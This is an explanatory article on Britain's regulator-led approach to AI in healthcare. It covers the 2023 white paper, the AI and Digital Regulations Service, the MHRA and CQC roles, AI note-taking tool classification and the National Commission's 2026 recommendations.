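# The UK AI and Digital Regulations Service and Britain's regulator-led approach to AI in healthcare

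## How Britain came to regulate AI through existing regulators

The AI and Digital Regulations Service is a website where four British health bodies jointly explain the rules for AI and other digital technology in health and social care. They write for developers, who make the technology, and adopters, who buy it or use it in care.

Britain has no general AI law and no AI regulator. Since March 2023 successive governments have asked existing regulators to oversee AI, each within its own field. Ministers called this a "regulator-led approach" in the white paper *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2023), which government policy still follows. Health was ahead of most sectors at the time because medical device law already covered software with a medical purpose.

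### Who regulates what in health

The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) regulates medical devices, including software that counts as one. The Care Quality Commission (CQC) regulates the organisations that provide health and adult social care in England, such as hospitals and care homes, but does not approve the software they buy. The Health Research Authority (HRA) oversees health research, including research that uses patient data, which developers often need to train and test a system. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) judges whether a technology works clinically and is worth its cost.

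These judgements are separate, so a company may lawfully sell a device that NICE does not think is worth the price. A hospital may also use a lawful device badly, which is a matter for the CQC.

An AI system will probably qualify as a medical device under the Medical Devices Regulations 2002 if its manufacturer intends it for a medical purpose, such as diagnosing or monitoring disease. The UK government explained the test this way in a 2026 evidence report for the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare, an independent body that advises the MHRA. The test is the same whatever technique the software uses, so a program for finding tumours in scans is a device whether it runs on a neural network or a few fixed rules. A chatbot that only books appointments is ordinarily not a device, however sophisticated it is, though data protection and consumer law may still apply to it.

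Once software counts as a device, its risk class, from Class I (the lowest) to Class III, determines who checks it. The MHRA's *Call for Evidence* (2025), also issued for the National Commission, describes how this works in Great Britain. Manufacturers of low-risk devices declare for themselves that the product meets the Regulations, so an AI company whose software falls in the lowest class needs no outside assessment before selling it. For medium-risk and high-risk devices, an independent organisation known as an approved body first examines the clinical evidence, the risk management, the manufacturer's quality system, and the labelling and instructions. The manufacturer then registers the device with the MHRA and may sell it. Northern Ireland follows EU device rules and requires the EU's CE marking.

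Manufacturers also have duties after the sale, known as post-market surveillance. Since June 2025, the rules in Great Britain have required them to follow a written surveillance plan, report serious incidents to the MHRA and investigate them, and report any significant rise in lesser incidents that they would not have to report individually.

### The white paper of March 2023

The white paper came from Rishi Sunak's Conservative government, which wanted a framework for the whole economy. The government chose not to write a legal definition of AI and instead described it by two characteristics that it thought made AI hard to regulate. The first is adaptivity. Developers train AI systems on data, and the systems work by finding patterns that people often cannot discern, sometimes in ways their programmers did not foresee, which makes outcomes hard to explain. The second is autonomy, meaning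 that some systems make decisions without a human's express intent or continuing control, which makes it hard to say who is responsible for the outcome.

One of the white paper's examples is an automated triage system that predicts a patient's condition from medical records and live health data (adaptivity), then recommends treatment to a clinician or directly to the patient (autonomy). If wrong advice harms the patient, it may be unclear who is liable, and the patient may struggle to get redress.

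Ministers gave two reasons for describing AI without rigidly defining it. Rigid definitions go out of date quickly, and the government didn't need one because it planned to regulate uses of AI rather than set blanket rules for particular technologies such as facial recognition or large language models. Ministers argued that a chatbot that sorts customer queries for an online clothing shop should not face the same rules as a similar chatbot used in medical diagnosis. They also argued against classing a whole sector as high-risk, because AI that spots superficial scratches on machinery poses little danger even in critical infrastructure. Regulators had told the government that a proper risk assessment should also include what is lost by not using AI, for example in healthcare. This focus on use resembles the intended-purpose test in medical device law, which is one reason the policy fitted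 fairly easily with the MHRA's existing work.

To keep the regulators pointing the same way, the government gave them five principles, which build on those of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD):

- **Safety, security and robustness.** A system should work reliably and securely throughout its life, and the people responsible should keep assessing its risks.
- **Appropriate transparency and explainability.** People should be able to find out when and why an organisation uses AI and, to a degree that fits the risk, how the system reaches its results.
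- **Fairness.** A system should not undermine legal rights, discriminate unfairly or create unfair market outcomes.
- **Accountability and governance.** Someone identifiable should answer for the system at each stage, from design to use.
- **Contestability and redress.** Where appropriate, people should be able to challenge a harmful decision or outcome.

The government admitted that its initial approach would create no new rights or routes to redress. A patient misdirected by a triage system would have the same legal remedies as before the white paper.

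The principles had no legal force either. Ministers feared that new statutory requirements would hold back innovation and slow the government's response to technical change. They expected to introduce a duty on regulators to have due regard to the principles "when parliamentary time allows". A regulator would then have had to show that it had considered each principle, but could still have concluded that its sector needed no action. The government reserved the right to drop the planned duty if monitoring showed that the voluntary arrangement worked. Some regulators had already told ministers that they lacked a statutory basis for applying the principles at all.

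Dividing responsibility for one technology among many regulators risks contradictory demands and gaps in coverage, and companies had complained of both. In response, the government planned to run a set of central functions itself, without creating a new regulator. Officials would keep a register of AI risks across the economy, scan for new ones, evaluate whether the framework was working, and look for conflicts in how regulators interpreted the principles. They would also support sandboxes, in which companies try out products under a regulator's supervision, and work towards compatibility with other countries' rules.

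Some regulators had begun to coordinate on their own initiative, and the white paper named two examples. One was the AI and Digital Regulations Service, which gathers the rules for a single sector, healthcare. The other was the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum, which brings together four regulators whose powers each cut across many sectors: the Competition and Markets Authority, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the Financial Conduct Authority and the communications regulator Ofcom. No health body belongs to the Forum, though the ICO enforces data protection law and so matters to anyone who handles patient records.

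### The response of February 2024

After a 12-week consultation, the UK government responded in a second paper, also titled *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2024). It kept the five principles and the focus on how AI is used. Many respondents had seen benefits in a statutory duty, but ministers left the principles voluntary and promised only to keep the question under review. They also agreed to examine whether there were gaps in regulators' existing powers.

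The government added money and a deadline. It announced £10 million to help regulators build expertise and tools for AI. Split evenly among the thirteen regulators that later published AI plans, that would be less than £800,000 each, enough for some specialists and research projects but hardly enough to transform a regulator. The government also backed a pilot advice service, the AI and Digital Hub, through which the Forum's members would jointly answer questions from companies with new products.

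Ministers wrote to named regulators asking each to publish its strategic approach to AI by 30 April 2024. They wanted to see what steps the regulator was taking under the white paper, what AI risks it saw in its field, whether it had the skills to deal with them, and what it planned for the next twelve months. The MHRA, which regulates products, received a letter, but the CQC, which inspects the places where staff use them, did not. The HRA and NICE were not on the list either, although the government encouraged any regulator that considered AI relevant to publish a plan. On 1 May the UK government published thirteen of the plans, including the MHRA's, in *Regulators’ strategic approaches to AI* (2024).

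The UK government conceded that its approach of regulating AI by use is hard to apply to the most capable general-purpose models, since they do not fit within any one regulator's remit. If a single model underlies both a healthcare system and a recruitment tool, a bias in it can cause harm in both. A company that deploys either one may be badly placed to find the flaw, yet existing law often reaches that company more easily than the model's developer. Ministers therefore set out a case for binding requirements on the small number of developers of the most capable models. They suggested identifying them by the computing power behind a model and its performance on tests of risky capabilities.

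The government did not propose a law, however. It wrote that the challenges of AI would "ultimately require legislative action in every country", but only "once understanding of risk has matured". Until then, Britain would rely on voluntary commitments from AI companies and on testing by its new AI Safety Institute, which is not a regulator and has since been renamed the AI Security Institute.

### The case for the approach and the case against

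The best argument for leaving AI to existing regulators is that they understand what can go wrong in their own fields. Judging whether a cancer-detection tool is safe requires knowledge of screening and clinical evidence, and a new AI regulator would have to acquire that knowledge or rely on the MHRA for it. The two would also have to agree on whose decision counts. *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, the government's white paper, said such a body would bring "complexity and confusion".

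The argument is stronger in health than in most sectors because the voluntary principles there supplement binding law. The MHRA can require a manufacturer to withdraw an unsafe device from the market, and serious breaches can lead to criminal prosecution. Ministers also pointed out that Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic supported the British approach, but their support is weaker evidence because the companies had an interest in avoiding new obligations.

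Critics, including the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body on data and AI, have objected mainly to the gaps between regulators and the principles' lack of legal force. The House of Commons science committee raised similar worries early on. *Will the UK’s unique AI regulatory model survive its election*, by the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, recounts that in August 2023 the committee urged a "tightly focused" AI law that would essentially have written the principles into statute. The committee's chair, Greg Clark, welcomed the review of gaps in February 2024 but stressed, in comments carried by Wired-Gov, how much the policy depended on regulators' capacity and coordination.

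Regulators have since asked for more help. On 4 February 2026, witnesses from the ICO, Ofcom and the Equality and Human Rights Commission gave evidence to Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights about their resources and powers. Computer Weekly reported that regulators needed more funding and closer cooperation, and counted at least 13 regulators with some responsibility for AI. According to its article *UK's 'deregulatory' AI approach won't protect human rights*, other witnesses to the inquiry told the committee that the policy would fail to deal with harms that AI can repeat on a large scale.

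The Joint Committee on Human Rights largely agreed. In *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), published on 14 September, the committee's chair, Alex Sobel, called for legislation to cover the whole AI supply chain and for a single AI regulator with enforcement powers. He said that no country yet had an approach fit for purpose.

The government replies that the law already applies to AI. In evidence published by UK Parliament, a government witness told the committee that existing liability rules do not distinguish between AI and linear regression or any other statistical method. On this view, regulators needed the capability to apply those rules, with technical support from the AI Security Institute. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reported that the formal response to the committee, dated 20 November,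 again stressed the role of specialist regulators.

This answers the few critics who claim that AI operates in a legal vacuum. It does less for a patient who has a legal right but cannot find out that software influenced a decision, or which of several companies caused the error. The criticism also applies to healthcare. Patients, clinicians and companies told the National Commission that current rules fit AI poorly, particularly where a system changes over time or behaves differently from one hospital to another. They also described uncertainty over liability as a significant barrier to adopting AI safely, according to the UK government report. These are problems within device regulation, and a single AI law would not necessarily solve them.

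### Where a general AI bill stands in late 2026

Labour, in office since July 2024, promised an AI bill but has not introduced one. The plan was narrow from the start. In evidence published by UK Parliament, a witness quoted the government as describing its scope as "tomorrow's models, not today's", and complained that even the consultation had been delayed.

Public alarm about AI rose sharply in the autumn of 2026, and ministers' language became firmer. "We will legislate wherever necessary," the AI minister promised on 12 October (Narayan, 2026, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*). The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), issued the same day, committed the government to exploring AI protections through an existing bill, the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, including ways to report serious incidents and near misses.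 One aim was to protect essential services such as hospitals. Ministers then tabled a clause that, according to Smith (2026) in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, would give them broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. If Parliament passes the clause, Britain will have significant powers over AI developers without a general AI law.

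On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a committee of senior MPs that agreement on international principles should come before a dedicated AI bill. He hopes to secure this at the G20 summit in November 2027, though he accepted that some safeguards might have to start sooner. He acknowledged that the cyber bill does not fully meet the wider challenges of AI. Business Quarter noted that the government has set no timetable for an AI bill, and that organisations that deploy AI keep their existing duties under data protection, equality, consumer and sector law.

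The business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, was blunter on 6 December. He rejected a new law on frontier AI, meaning the most advanced models, and said that independent testing before release should not become a legal duty. He argued that Britain might lose access to those models if it acted alone (Constantin, 2026, *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’*). That argument is about binding the developers of frontier models and has much less bearing on rules for AI in a particular sector. Makers of medical devices, for example, already have to meet legal conditions before they can sell in Britain. Liam Byrne, the Labour MP who chairs the Commons business committee, disputes the argument even for frontier models, saying that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in the country.

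## The AI and Digital Regulations Service from 2021 to today

### How the service began

The service grew out of complaints about scattered rules, and work on it began more than two years before the white paper. The NHS AI Lab, a national programme for the safe use of AI in the NHS, funded the project, and NICE oversaw it. NICE's tender document, *Requirements Specification for AI Multi Agency Advice Service Evaluation*, scheduled the work for July 2020 to March 2023. *Reflections on building the AI and Digital Regulations Service* (Flockenhaus, 2024), a blog post by a CQC policy manager, dates the four bodies' partnership to 2021. They initially called the service the multi-agency advisory service.

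The partners started by asking users what problems they had. *What do developers and adopters of AI health technologies want* (Wheeler, 2021) described interviews with 10 developers, nine adopters and 15 representative organisations, such as industry bodies. Many could not tell legally required processes from guidance that was merely useful. Both developers and adopters were unsure which body was responsible for each rule and when in a product's life it applied. One had to "go from agency to agency" to find the information. Many turned first to their personal networks or local research groups rather than the national regulators.

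Government assessors reviewed the prototype in October 2021 and passed it. The *NICE AI Regulation Service alpha assessment* (2022), from NHSX, the unit then in charge of digital technology in the NHS, records the team's finding that the existing system favoured experienced companies with staff to handle regulation. It was harder for technology firms new to healthcare and for clinicians' start-ups new to AI. But the assessors warned that the team's research risked a bias towards people who already understood public-sector rules, when newcomers most needed help.

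The four bodies then had to work out where their remits met, which Flockenhaus remembers as a steep learning curve. According to *Navigating the Future* (Boffa, 2024), they mapped the main legal requirements and best-practice guidance, then turned the map into the website's text. User testing led the team to replace its original labels for duties, "must" and "should", with "legal requirement" and "best practice". The team also dropped a plan for user accounts because the NHS Innovation Service, a separate website that helps companies bring products into the NHS, already had them.

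An early version with guidance for developers went live in August 2022, according to NHS England's *The multi-agency advisory service (MAAS)*. The service launched fully on 12 June 2023, with guidance for adopters and its present name. Less than three months earlier, the white paper had cited the project as an example of coordination.

### What the site holds

The site has separate guidance for developers and adopters, along with case studies, blog posts and a glossary. Labels on each guidance page show which body it comes from, when it was last reviewed, whether the law requires the step, and where in the UK it applies. The location label matters because the CQC covers only England, while the MHRA regulates devices across the UK. In the AI and Digital Regulations Service's *All adopters' guidance*, for instance, the page on clinical risk management is labelled "England" and "legally required",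 while the page on weighing up the evidence for a product applies to the whole UK and is best practice.

The adopters' guidance follows the order in which a hospital would buy and use a product. It begins with whether the hospital needs AI at all, since a simpler solution may exist, and ends with how to retire an old system. In *Finding clarity in AI Regulation*, Ashraf (2026), a clinician new to the subject, found the guidance logical and easy to follow. However, the service had invited the review, and Ashraf read the guidance as a potential adopter and was not trying to get a real product into use.

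### An example: an AI tool for skin lesions

Suppose a company is building software that analyses a photograph of a mole and estimates the chance that it is cancerous.

The company first needs photographs to train and test the software. If it wants to use NHS patients' images for research, it applies to the HRA through the Integrated Research Application System, an online form that several approval bodies share. To use identifiable images without the patients' consent, it needs further approval from the HRA, which takes advice from its Confidentiality Advisory Group. Data protection law, which the ICO enforces, also applies. If the company later wants to try the unfinished tool on patients, it may also have to notify the MHRA of a clinical investigation.

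Software for detecting cancer is plainly a medical device, so before selling the tool the company has to work out its class. That depends largely on a rule that puts devices for "direct diagnosis" in Class IIa, one step above the lowest. MHRA's *Ambient voice technology-enabled products* (2026), guidance on AI note-taking tools that also explains this rule, gives three ways in which software can fall under it:

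- it provides the diagnosis by itself;
- it provides decisive information for a diagnosis;
- its maker claims that it can do, or support, a clinician's diagnostic work.

A cancer risk estimate that a doctor will rely on to decide who needs a biopsy very probably meets the second test. Selling the tool to the public as a phone app would not avoid the rule, since for lay users even an indicative diagnosis may be enough. The company therefore needs a certificate from an approved body before it registers the device with the MHRA.

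NHS buyers will also ask the company to meet DCB0129, NHS England's clinical safety standard for developers, which requires a documented risk assessment, and to complete the Digital Technology Assessment Criteria (DTAC). The DTAC is a questionnaire on clinical safety, data protection, technical assurance, usability, and how well the product works with other systems.

NICE may then evaluate whether the tool is worth using. If a product is promising but has gaps in its evidence, NICE can make an early value assessment, which may recommend use in the NHS while hospitals collect more data. In May 2025, NICE conditionally recommended an AI skin cancer system for three years, according to the AI and Digital Regulations Service's *Latest news*. Hospitals have less reason to buy a tool that NICE does not support.

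A hospital that wants to use the tool must follow DCB0160, the adopters' counterpart to the developers' standard, DCB0129. It must check that the company has met DCB0129 and assess the risks of using the tool in its own clinics. A tool that is safe as a second opinion for dermatologists could be dangerous if the hospital used it to turn patients away without seeing them. The service also advises the hospital to check for NICE guidance, and to review the product against NICE's evidence standards even if guidance exists, because software changes after it is evaluated.

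The ICO again regulates data protection. The hospital establishes whether it or the company controls the patients' data, and considers a formal assessment of the privacy risks. Public bodies must also consider equality, which here means checking that the tool works on darker as well as lighter skin.

CQC inspectors may look at how the hospital uses the software. NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* lists what inspectors may check when a provider brings in new technology, including whether the technology fits safely into patients' care, whether staff have been trained, and whether there is a process for reporting problems. If the tool misses a melanoma, staff should report it to the manufacturer and the MHRA, and the manufacturer must investigate.

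By this point the company and the hospital have dealt with the HRA, the ICO, an approved body, the MHRA, NHS England, NICE and possibly the CQC. The service explains the steps and puts them in order but does not merge them, so each body still has its own forms and timetable and makes its own decision.

### Less advice than the launch promised

The service was meant to offer advice as well as a website. The Health Research Authority's launch notice, *One-stop-shop for artificial intelligence and digital regulations for health and social care* (2023), promised developers and adopters "access to specialist support" from the partners and said the service could respond to individual enquiries by putting people in touch with the right organisation. The authority's *Artificial intelligence and digital regulations service* describes advice as one of the service's two main parts, with bespoke help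 on complex questions through the NHS Innovation Service.

The AI and Digital Regulations Service now tells visitors that it does not provide direct advisory support and refers them to pages listing help elsewhere. A company with an unusual product can still ask the MHRA or NICE for advice, but it has to approach each body separately, which Wheeler's interviewees had complained about.

The AI and Digital Regulations Service's *Navigating the complex world of regulation* describes workshops that NHS England and CERSI-AI, a research centre on the regulation of AI in health, held with developers and clinicians. Participants still found the route to adoption fragmented and hard to navigate. They wanted a clear starting point, realistic timescales, templates, and better signposting to live support. The organisers concluded that innovators "don't need more guidance" but do need better-structured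 help with specific tasks. In 2021, NHSX's assessors had similarly urged the team to try checklists and triage tools as well as pages of text.

Funding may be part of the explanation. NHS England commissions the service, and the service's website still lists the NHS AI Lab as its funder. But *Large-scale system-level digitalisation initiatives in the National Health Service in England*, a comparison of three NHS technology programmes, gives the Lab's dates as 2019 to 2024 and its funding as £143.5 million. The website's funding information therefore looks out of date, and it is unclear who funds the service now.

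The AI and Digital Regulations Service updates its guidance infrequently. Its change log, *What's new*, lists 17 changes in all. Of the seven entries under 2025, five only reflect new guidance or new links from the ICO. Several of the adopters' pages have not been reviewed since 2023. The page on clinical risk management, last reviewed in January 2023, still attributes the standards to NHS Digital, which merged into NHS England the following month. Its instructions for adopters include "present your findings to the adopter", a line that probably came from the developers' version. The news page is more current, with items up to October 2026.

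More than three years after the launch, a banner on the site still reads "BETA This is a new service". In British government practice, the public can use a service in beta while its team is still testing and improving it. The team normally has to pass a further assessment before calling the service live. The partners do not seem to have explained publicly why this one has stayed in beta.

The partners do not appear to have published usage figures. NHSX's assessors pressed the team on how it would measure success. One measure the team proposed was the number of visitors who stayed on a guidance page for more than 30 seconds, which would be little evidence of whether they then built safer products. The partners hired the research institute RAND Europe to evaluate the project and identify better measures, but RAND Europe's *Process evaluation of the Multi-Agency Advisory Service (MAAS)* describes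 its aims and methods and gives no results. *Harnessing user feedback* (Evans, 2024) explains that the team collects comments through surveys and drop-in sessions, and quotes praise from one user. It is therefore hard to know whether many developers use the site, or whether those who do make fewer mistakes.

### The case of AI note-taking tools

Official bodies have set different requirements for AI note-taking tools, also known as ambient scribes or ambient voice technology. These tools listen to a consultation and produce a transcript, a summary or a draft letter. Many now use large language models, which can omit details or invent them.

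In October 2025 NHS England invited suppliers to join a national registry that NHS buyers could consult. Its notice, *Supplier Ambient Voice Technology (AVT) Self Certified Registry* (2025), required every supplier to show that its product was registered with the MHRA as a Class I medical device. Some companies already classified their products this way. *AI Airlock Scope of Intended Purpose Simulation Report* reports that the maker of TORTUS, a tool in the MHRA's AI Airlock testing programme, had declared it a Class I device.

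The MHRA's guidance of 29 July 2026 took a different approach and applied the usual test of intended purpose. The MHRA judges that purpose by a product's instructions, labelling and advertising. Of the guidance's nine examples, five are not devices, including a tool that summarises a consultation for a clinician to check and one that suggests clinical codes for conditions mentioned aloud. The other four are devices, including a tool that suggests diagnoses and one that orders tests without asking the clinician.

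One pair of examples has attracted particular criticism. The two tools work identically, and each only summarises the conversation, but the second counts as a medical device because its maker advertises that it "guides diagnosis and treatment planning and improves patient outcomes". A disclaimer such as "not for diagnosis" does not help a manufacturer whose advertising implies the opposite.

The two positions did not strictly contradict each other, because a buyer can require more than the law does. But together they made little sense for a company with a plain transcription tool, which had to either stay off the registry or register the tool as a medical device when, under the MHRA's interpretation, it was not one.

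NHS England largely resolved the conflict on the day the guidance came out. In a joint letter with the MHRA, *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* (2026), it told NHS organisations that some tools which only transcribe, summarise, draft letters or suggest codes are not devices. It also asked them to make sure that products have device certification "where applicable", and to watch for new features that could change a product's status. NHS England's revised notice, *Supplier Ambient Voice Technology (AVT) Self Certified Registry*, no longer lists Class I registration as a requirement, but its opening paragraph still states, apparently by oversight, that suppliers "must hold class 1 Medical Device Accreditation".

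Doctors' groups objected to the substance of the MHRA decision. The Royal College of Physicians argued in *RCP expresses concern over MHRA decision* that a tool that selects what goes into a summary is already making judgements that can affect care. It also feared that responsibility for errors would fall more heavily on clinicians and hospitals. BMJ Group's *AI scribes* reported a further worry, that the tools discard sound classified as unimportant before they transcribe anything. A doctor who checks the summary may be unable to tell what is missing.

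These are serious concerns, but they are mostly objections to the law that the MHRA has to apply. Class I status also offered less protection than it might seem, since it involves no outside assessment. It did bring post-market surveillance duties, which makers of non-device tools do not have. However, NHS England still requires suppliers on the registry to complete the DTAC and explain how they monitor performance. NHS England's *Ambient Voice Technology Self-Certified Supplier Registry* (2026) listed 30 suppliers by October 2026 and leaves checking the products to local NHS organisations.

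The AI and Digital Regulations Service did not keep up with the change. Its news page still carries the October 2025 item stating that suppliers must hold Class I accreditation. The page has items from September and October 2026 but does not list the MHRA's July 2026 guidance. NHS England's guidance on these tools sends adopters to the service for help with regulation, so a hospital manager who relied on the news page could wrongly reject a lawful product.

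The service has no power to settle a disagreement of this kind, because the MHRA decides how it interprets device law and NHS England decides what suppliers must show to join its registry. But the service could mark the old item as superseded, link to the new guidance, and ask NHS England to correct the leftover sentence. In 2021, NHSX's assessors had already asked how users would learn that a rule had changed since their last visit, and suggested removing outdated pages from the partners' own websites. The service now offers email alerts about changes to its content, but these help only when someone has updated that content.

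## The plans of the MHRA and CQC and the reforms agreed in 2026

### The MHRA's plan of April 2024

The MHRA answered the government's request for an AI plan on 30 April 2024, the day of the deadline. *Impact of AI on the regulation of medical products* (2024) covers the agency's three roles: regulating AI products, using AI itself, and assessing evidence that companies increasingly produce with AI.

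The MHRA thought device law already matched the white paper's five principles well. This was reasonable for safety and transparency, because manufacturers must manage a device's risks throughout its life, state clearly what it is for, and tell its intended users how it works. For fairness, the MHRA relied more on encouragement, pointing manufacturers to an international technical report on bias in AI and to recommendations from STANDING Together, a project on diversity in health datasets. On accountability, it planned to clarify manufacturers' existing duties and strengthen those of other companies in the supply chain.

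The MHRA's weakest answer was on contestability and redress. It wrote that monitoring changes to a product would help, and that anyone can report a concern about a device through its Yellow Card scheme. A report may alert the MHRA to a faulty product, but it gives patients no way to challenge a decision about their own care.

The plan also promised two important changes to the rules. First, the MHRA said its reformed regulations would move many AI products from Class I, which requires no independent assessment, into higher device classes.

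The second concerned updates. Developers often want to retrain or adjust an AI model after sale, but device rules are designed for products that stay much the same, and a significant change can require a new assessment. The MHRA and the American and Canadian regulators had published principles for "predetermined change control plans". In these plans, a manufacturer describes the changes it expects to make and how it will test each one. Once the plan is approved, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new assessment. The MHRA intended to write these plans into device law, on a voluntary basis at first.

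Reform has been slower than the MHRA hoped. The agency aimed to have stronger incident-reporting rules in place by the summer of 2024, but they did not take effect until June 2025. The changes to device classes and updates were still to come in autumn 2026.

Staffing may be part of the reason. In April 2024 the MHRA had the equivalent of about three full-time employees working on AI medical devices, and expected to have seven or eight within a year. Around 15 people worked on the agency's own use of AI alongside other tasks.

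The MHRA had been using AI since the pandemic, when it introduced a system to help process reports of suspected side effects from COVID-19 vaccines. It had trained and validated the system on more than 100,000 earlier vaccine reports. The system checks that details in a report's free text also appear in the coded fields that staff search for warning signs. The agency was also exploring the use of machine learning to find gaps and inconsistencies in medicines licence applications. Human assessors would still decide whether a medicine's benefits outweigh its risks.

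The MHRA argued that it must ask the same safety questions about evidence that companies produce with AI, even if, for example, a computer simulation replaces an animal study. According to HTN's *National Commission into AI regulation highlights shared accountability post market surveillance innovation* (2026), an article on a health technology news site, the MHRA now plans to test this kind of evidence directly in a separate sandbox for AI tools that predict how the body will absorb a medicine or whether it may cause harm.

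### Judging a product and judging the organisation that uses it

The MHRA's plan covers little of what happens inside GP surgeries and care homes, which the CQC regulates in England. It names the CQC as one of the bodies the MHRA works with when a safety concern involves several products and professionals. The government had not asked the CQC for its own AI plan. In July 2025 the CQC issued guidance on AI for the GP practices that use it, rather than the companies that make it.

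The MHRA and the CQC would have different concerns about, for example, a tool that a practice buys to rank patients' online requests by urgency. If the tool is a medical device, the MHRA is concerned with whether it ranks requests accurately and safely enough for its manufacturer's stated purpose, and the answer applies to every practice that buys it. The CQC is concerned with the care that this one practice gives its patients, which could be poor even if the tool works well. Inspectors might ask who checks the ranking, what staff do when it looks wrong, and how patients who can't use the online form get an appointment.

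The CQC can't order a manufacturer to fix its software, and the MHRA doesn't inspect how a practice trains its receptionists. But the CQC covers a wider range of software, because its inspectors can look at how a provider uses any software that affects care, including plain transcription tools that fall outside device law.

This division works least well when a product's use gradually changes. A manufacturer may add features, or staff may start relying on a tool for a new task. The MHRA assesses the product's stated purpose and may not hear about the new use, while a CQC inspector may see the new use without knowing that it falls outside that purpose.

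### The AI Airlock

The MHRA designed the AI Airlock, its sandbox for AI medical devices, to find problems like this. It planned a pilot for spring 2024, with money from the NHS AI Lab. Companies bring real products and work through the regulatory difficulties with the MHRA, the NHS, approved bodies and other regulators.

One Airlock workshop, on changes of use, involved the companies Numan and TORTUS, which makes an AI note-taking tool. According to the MHRA, participants examined how a product's functions, links to other systems and everyday use can change its purpose and therefore its class. They also tested controls on "off-label" use, meaning use outside the stated purpose, and on performance drift, in which a system becomes less accurate over time, for instance because a hospital's patients or equipment change.

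The programme's second phase produced a set of reports in 2026. The MHRA's *Advancing AI regulation in healthcare* (2026) includes the lesson that many of the same safety questions arise whether or not a tool counts as a medical device. In both cases, developers and the organisations that use their products share responsibility for safety.

Applications opened on 6 October 2026 for the third phase of the Airlock, which will concentrate on post-market surveillance, according to the Health Research Authority's *Government response to AI in healthcare recommendations published* (2026). The MHRA will test ways to monitor and manage AI devices once they are in use, and plans to base future guidance on the results. The Airlock can show where a rule fails, but it is a poor guide to how often things go wrong in the wider market, because it works with a small number of companies that chose to apply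 and are probably more careful than the average manufacturer.

### What the National Commission heard

The MHRA set up the National Commission in September 2025 to advise it on a new framework. Its chair is Alastair Denniston, an NHS eye specialist who heads the research centre CERSI-AI. The deputy chair is Henrietta Hughes, a GP and the Patient Safety Commissioner for England. The Commission is independent, but the MHRA provided its staff, and the MHRA's chief executive, Lawrence Tallon, chaired one of its four working groups.

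A public call for evidence ran for about six weeks from December 2025 and drew 761 responses. The MHRA (2026) counted 511 from individuals and 238 from organisations. Every question was optional, and the other 12 respondents did not say which they were. Most of the organisations did not develop AI products, and only 16% had one on the market.

Respondents disagreed most sharply over whether the rules are too strict. Among patients and the public, 77% thought them too loose or somewhat loose, while 65% of industry respondents thought them too restrictive or somewhat restrictive. Healthcare professionals were more likely to consider the rules loose than restrictive, by 52% to 37%, while the organisations that employ them were more likely to consider them restrictive, by 48% to 38%.

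Respondents agreed more about what was missing. In every group, including industry, at least 58% disagreed that current rules are sufficient on safety and performance. A company can find the rules both restrictive and inadequate if it spends months on paperwork that does little for safety and still has no clear standard for the risks it worries about.

In most groups, between 54% and 59% of respondents wanted "significant reform" without a "complete overhaul". Patients and the public were evenly divided between the two, at 34% and 35%. They were also much more worried about data, with 82% saying the rules on data governance and privacy were insufficient, whereas more industry respondents thought these rules sufficient than not.

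These people chose to respond, so the percentages don't measure what the public as a whole thinks. People with strong views or a product to sell are more likely to answer a consultation on device regulation. In their foreword to the MHRA summary, Denniston and Hughes wrote that opinions became more nuanced when people could discuss real examples and trade-offs. The Commission also had better evidence on public opinion, including a nationally representative poll. The Health Foundation, a charity and the Commission's research partner, ran workshops with 78 members of the public in Cardiff, Milton Keynes and York. The participants' top priority was accuracy, and they saw human oversight as a condition for using AI at all.

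Respondents to the call for evidence also complained about the regulators, describing duplicated requirements and fragmented oversight. They said poor coordination added to their workload and made it difficult to comply. Developers had told Wheeler much the same in 2021, before the AI and Digital Regulations Service existed.

Between 77% and 88% of each group said that the law on liability had gaps or was insufficient, but they disagreed about who should be liable when an AI system contributes to harm. Some chose the clinician who uses it, others chose the hospital or the manufacturer, and many wanted to divide liability according to the circumstances. Some healthcare professionals also did not know that the Yellow Card scheme covers medical devices, so the MHRA may never hear about some AI errors.

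### The 44 recommendations

The Commission published its 44 recommendations on 10 September 2026. According to the MHRA's *What the National Commission’s recommendations mean for you* (2026), the Commission's central conclusion is that regulation must become more proportionate, cover a product's whole life and involve the whole health system. The Commission thought a single assessment before sale was not enough for products that may change afterwards.

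The first recommendation concerns which products count as medical devices and how to classify them. HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility* reports that the Commission found manufacturers have self-declared many AI products as Class I, which leaves regulators with a limited understanding of the risks and benefits. The Commission thought some of these products may need more oversight before use, and it wanted a clearer definition of a medical device.

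ABHI, a trade association for health technology companies, complained to the Commission that enforcement over self-declared products had been "especially low-visibility". Responsible companies lose out if competitors can put a product in the wrong class without consequences. But each product moved up a class would need an approved body's assessment, which takes time and money that a small company may not have. The effect will therefore depend on which products the MHRA moves to a higher class.

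The Commission proposed authorising promising new products in stages. The MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026) compares this to L-plates for learner drivers. A manufacturer would first deploy its product under close supervision, for example with NHS organisations that can show they are ready to use AI safely. It would collect evidence and then apply for fuller authorisation.

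The argument for this is that laboratory tests and old patient records can't fully show how a system will behave in a busy clinic. But the first patients would be exposed to a product backed by less evidence than patients can expect today. The hospitals best prepared for AI are also unlikely to be typical, so a tool that works well in them could do badly elsewhere.

Staged authorisation may also bring in the Health Research Authority (HRA). If a hospital uses a new tool on patients partly to collect evidence about it, that may count as research, and the HRA's rules would then apply. The HRA said in *HRA welcomes new recommendations on AI regulation in healthcare* (2026) that it had asked the Commission for more clarity about when work with AI counts as research. Without that clarity, staged authorisation could add another approval and slow the access it is meant to speed up.

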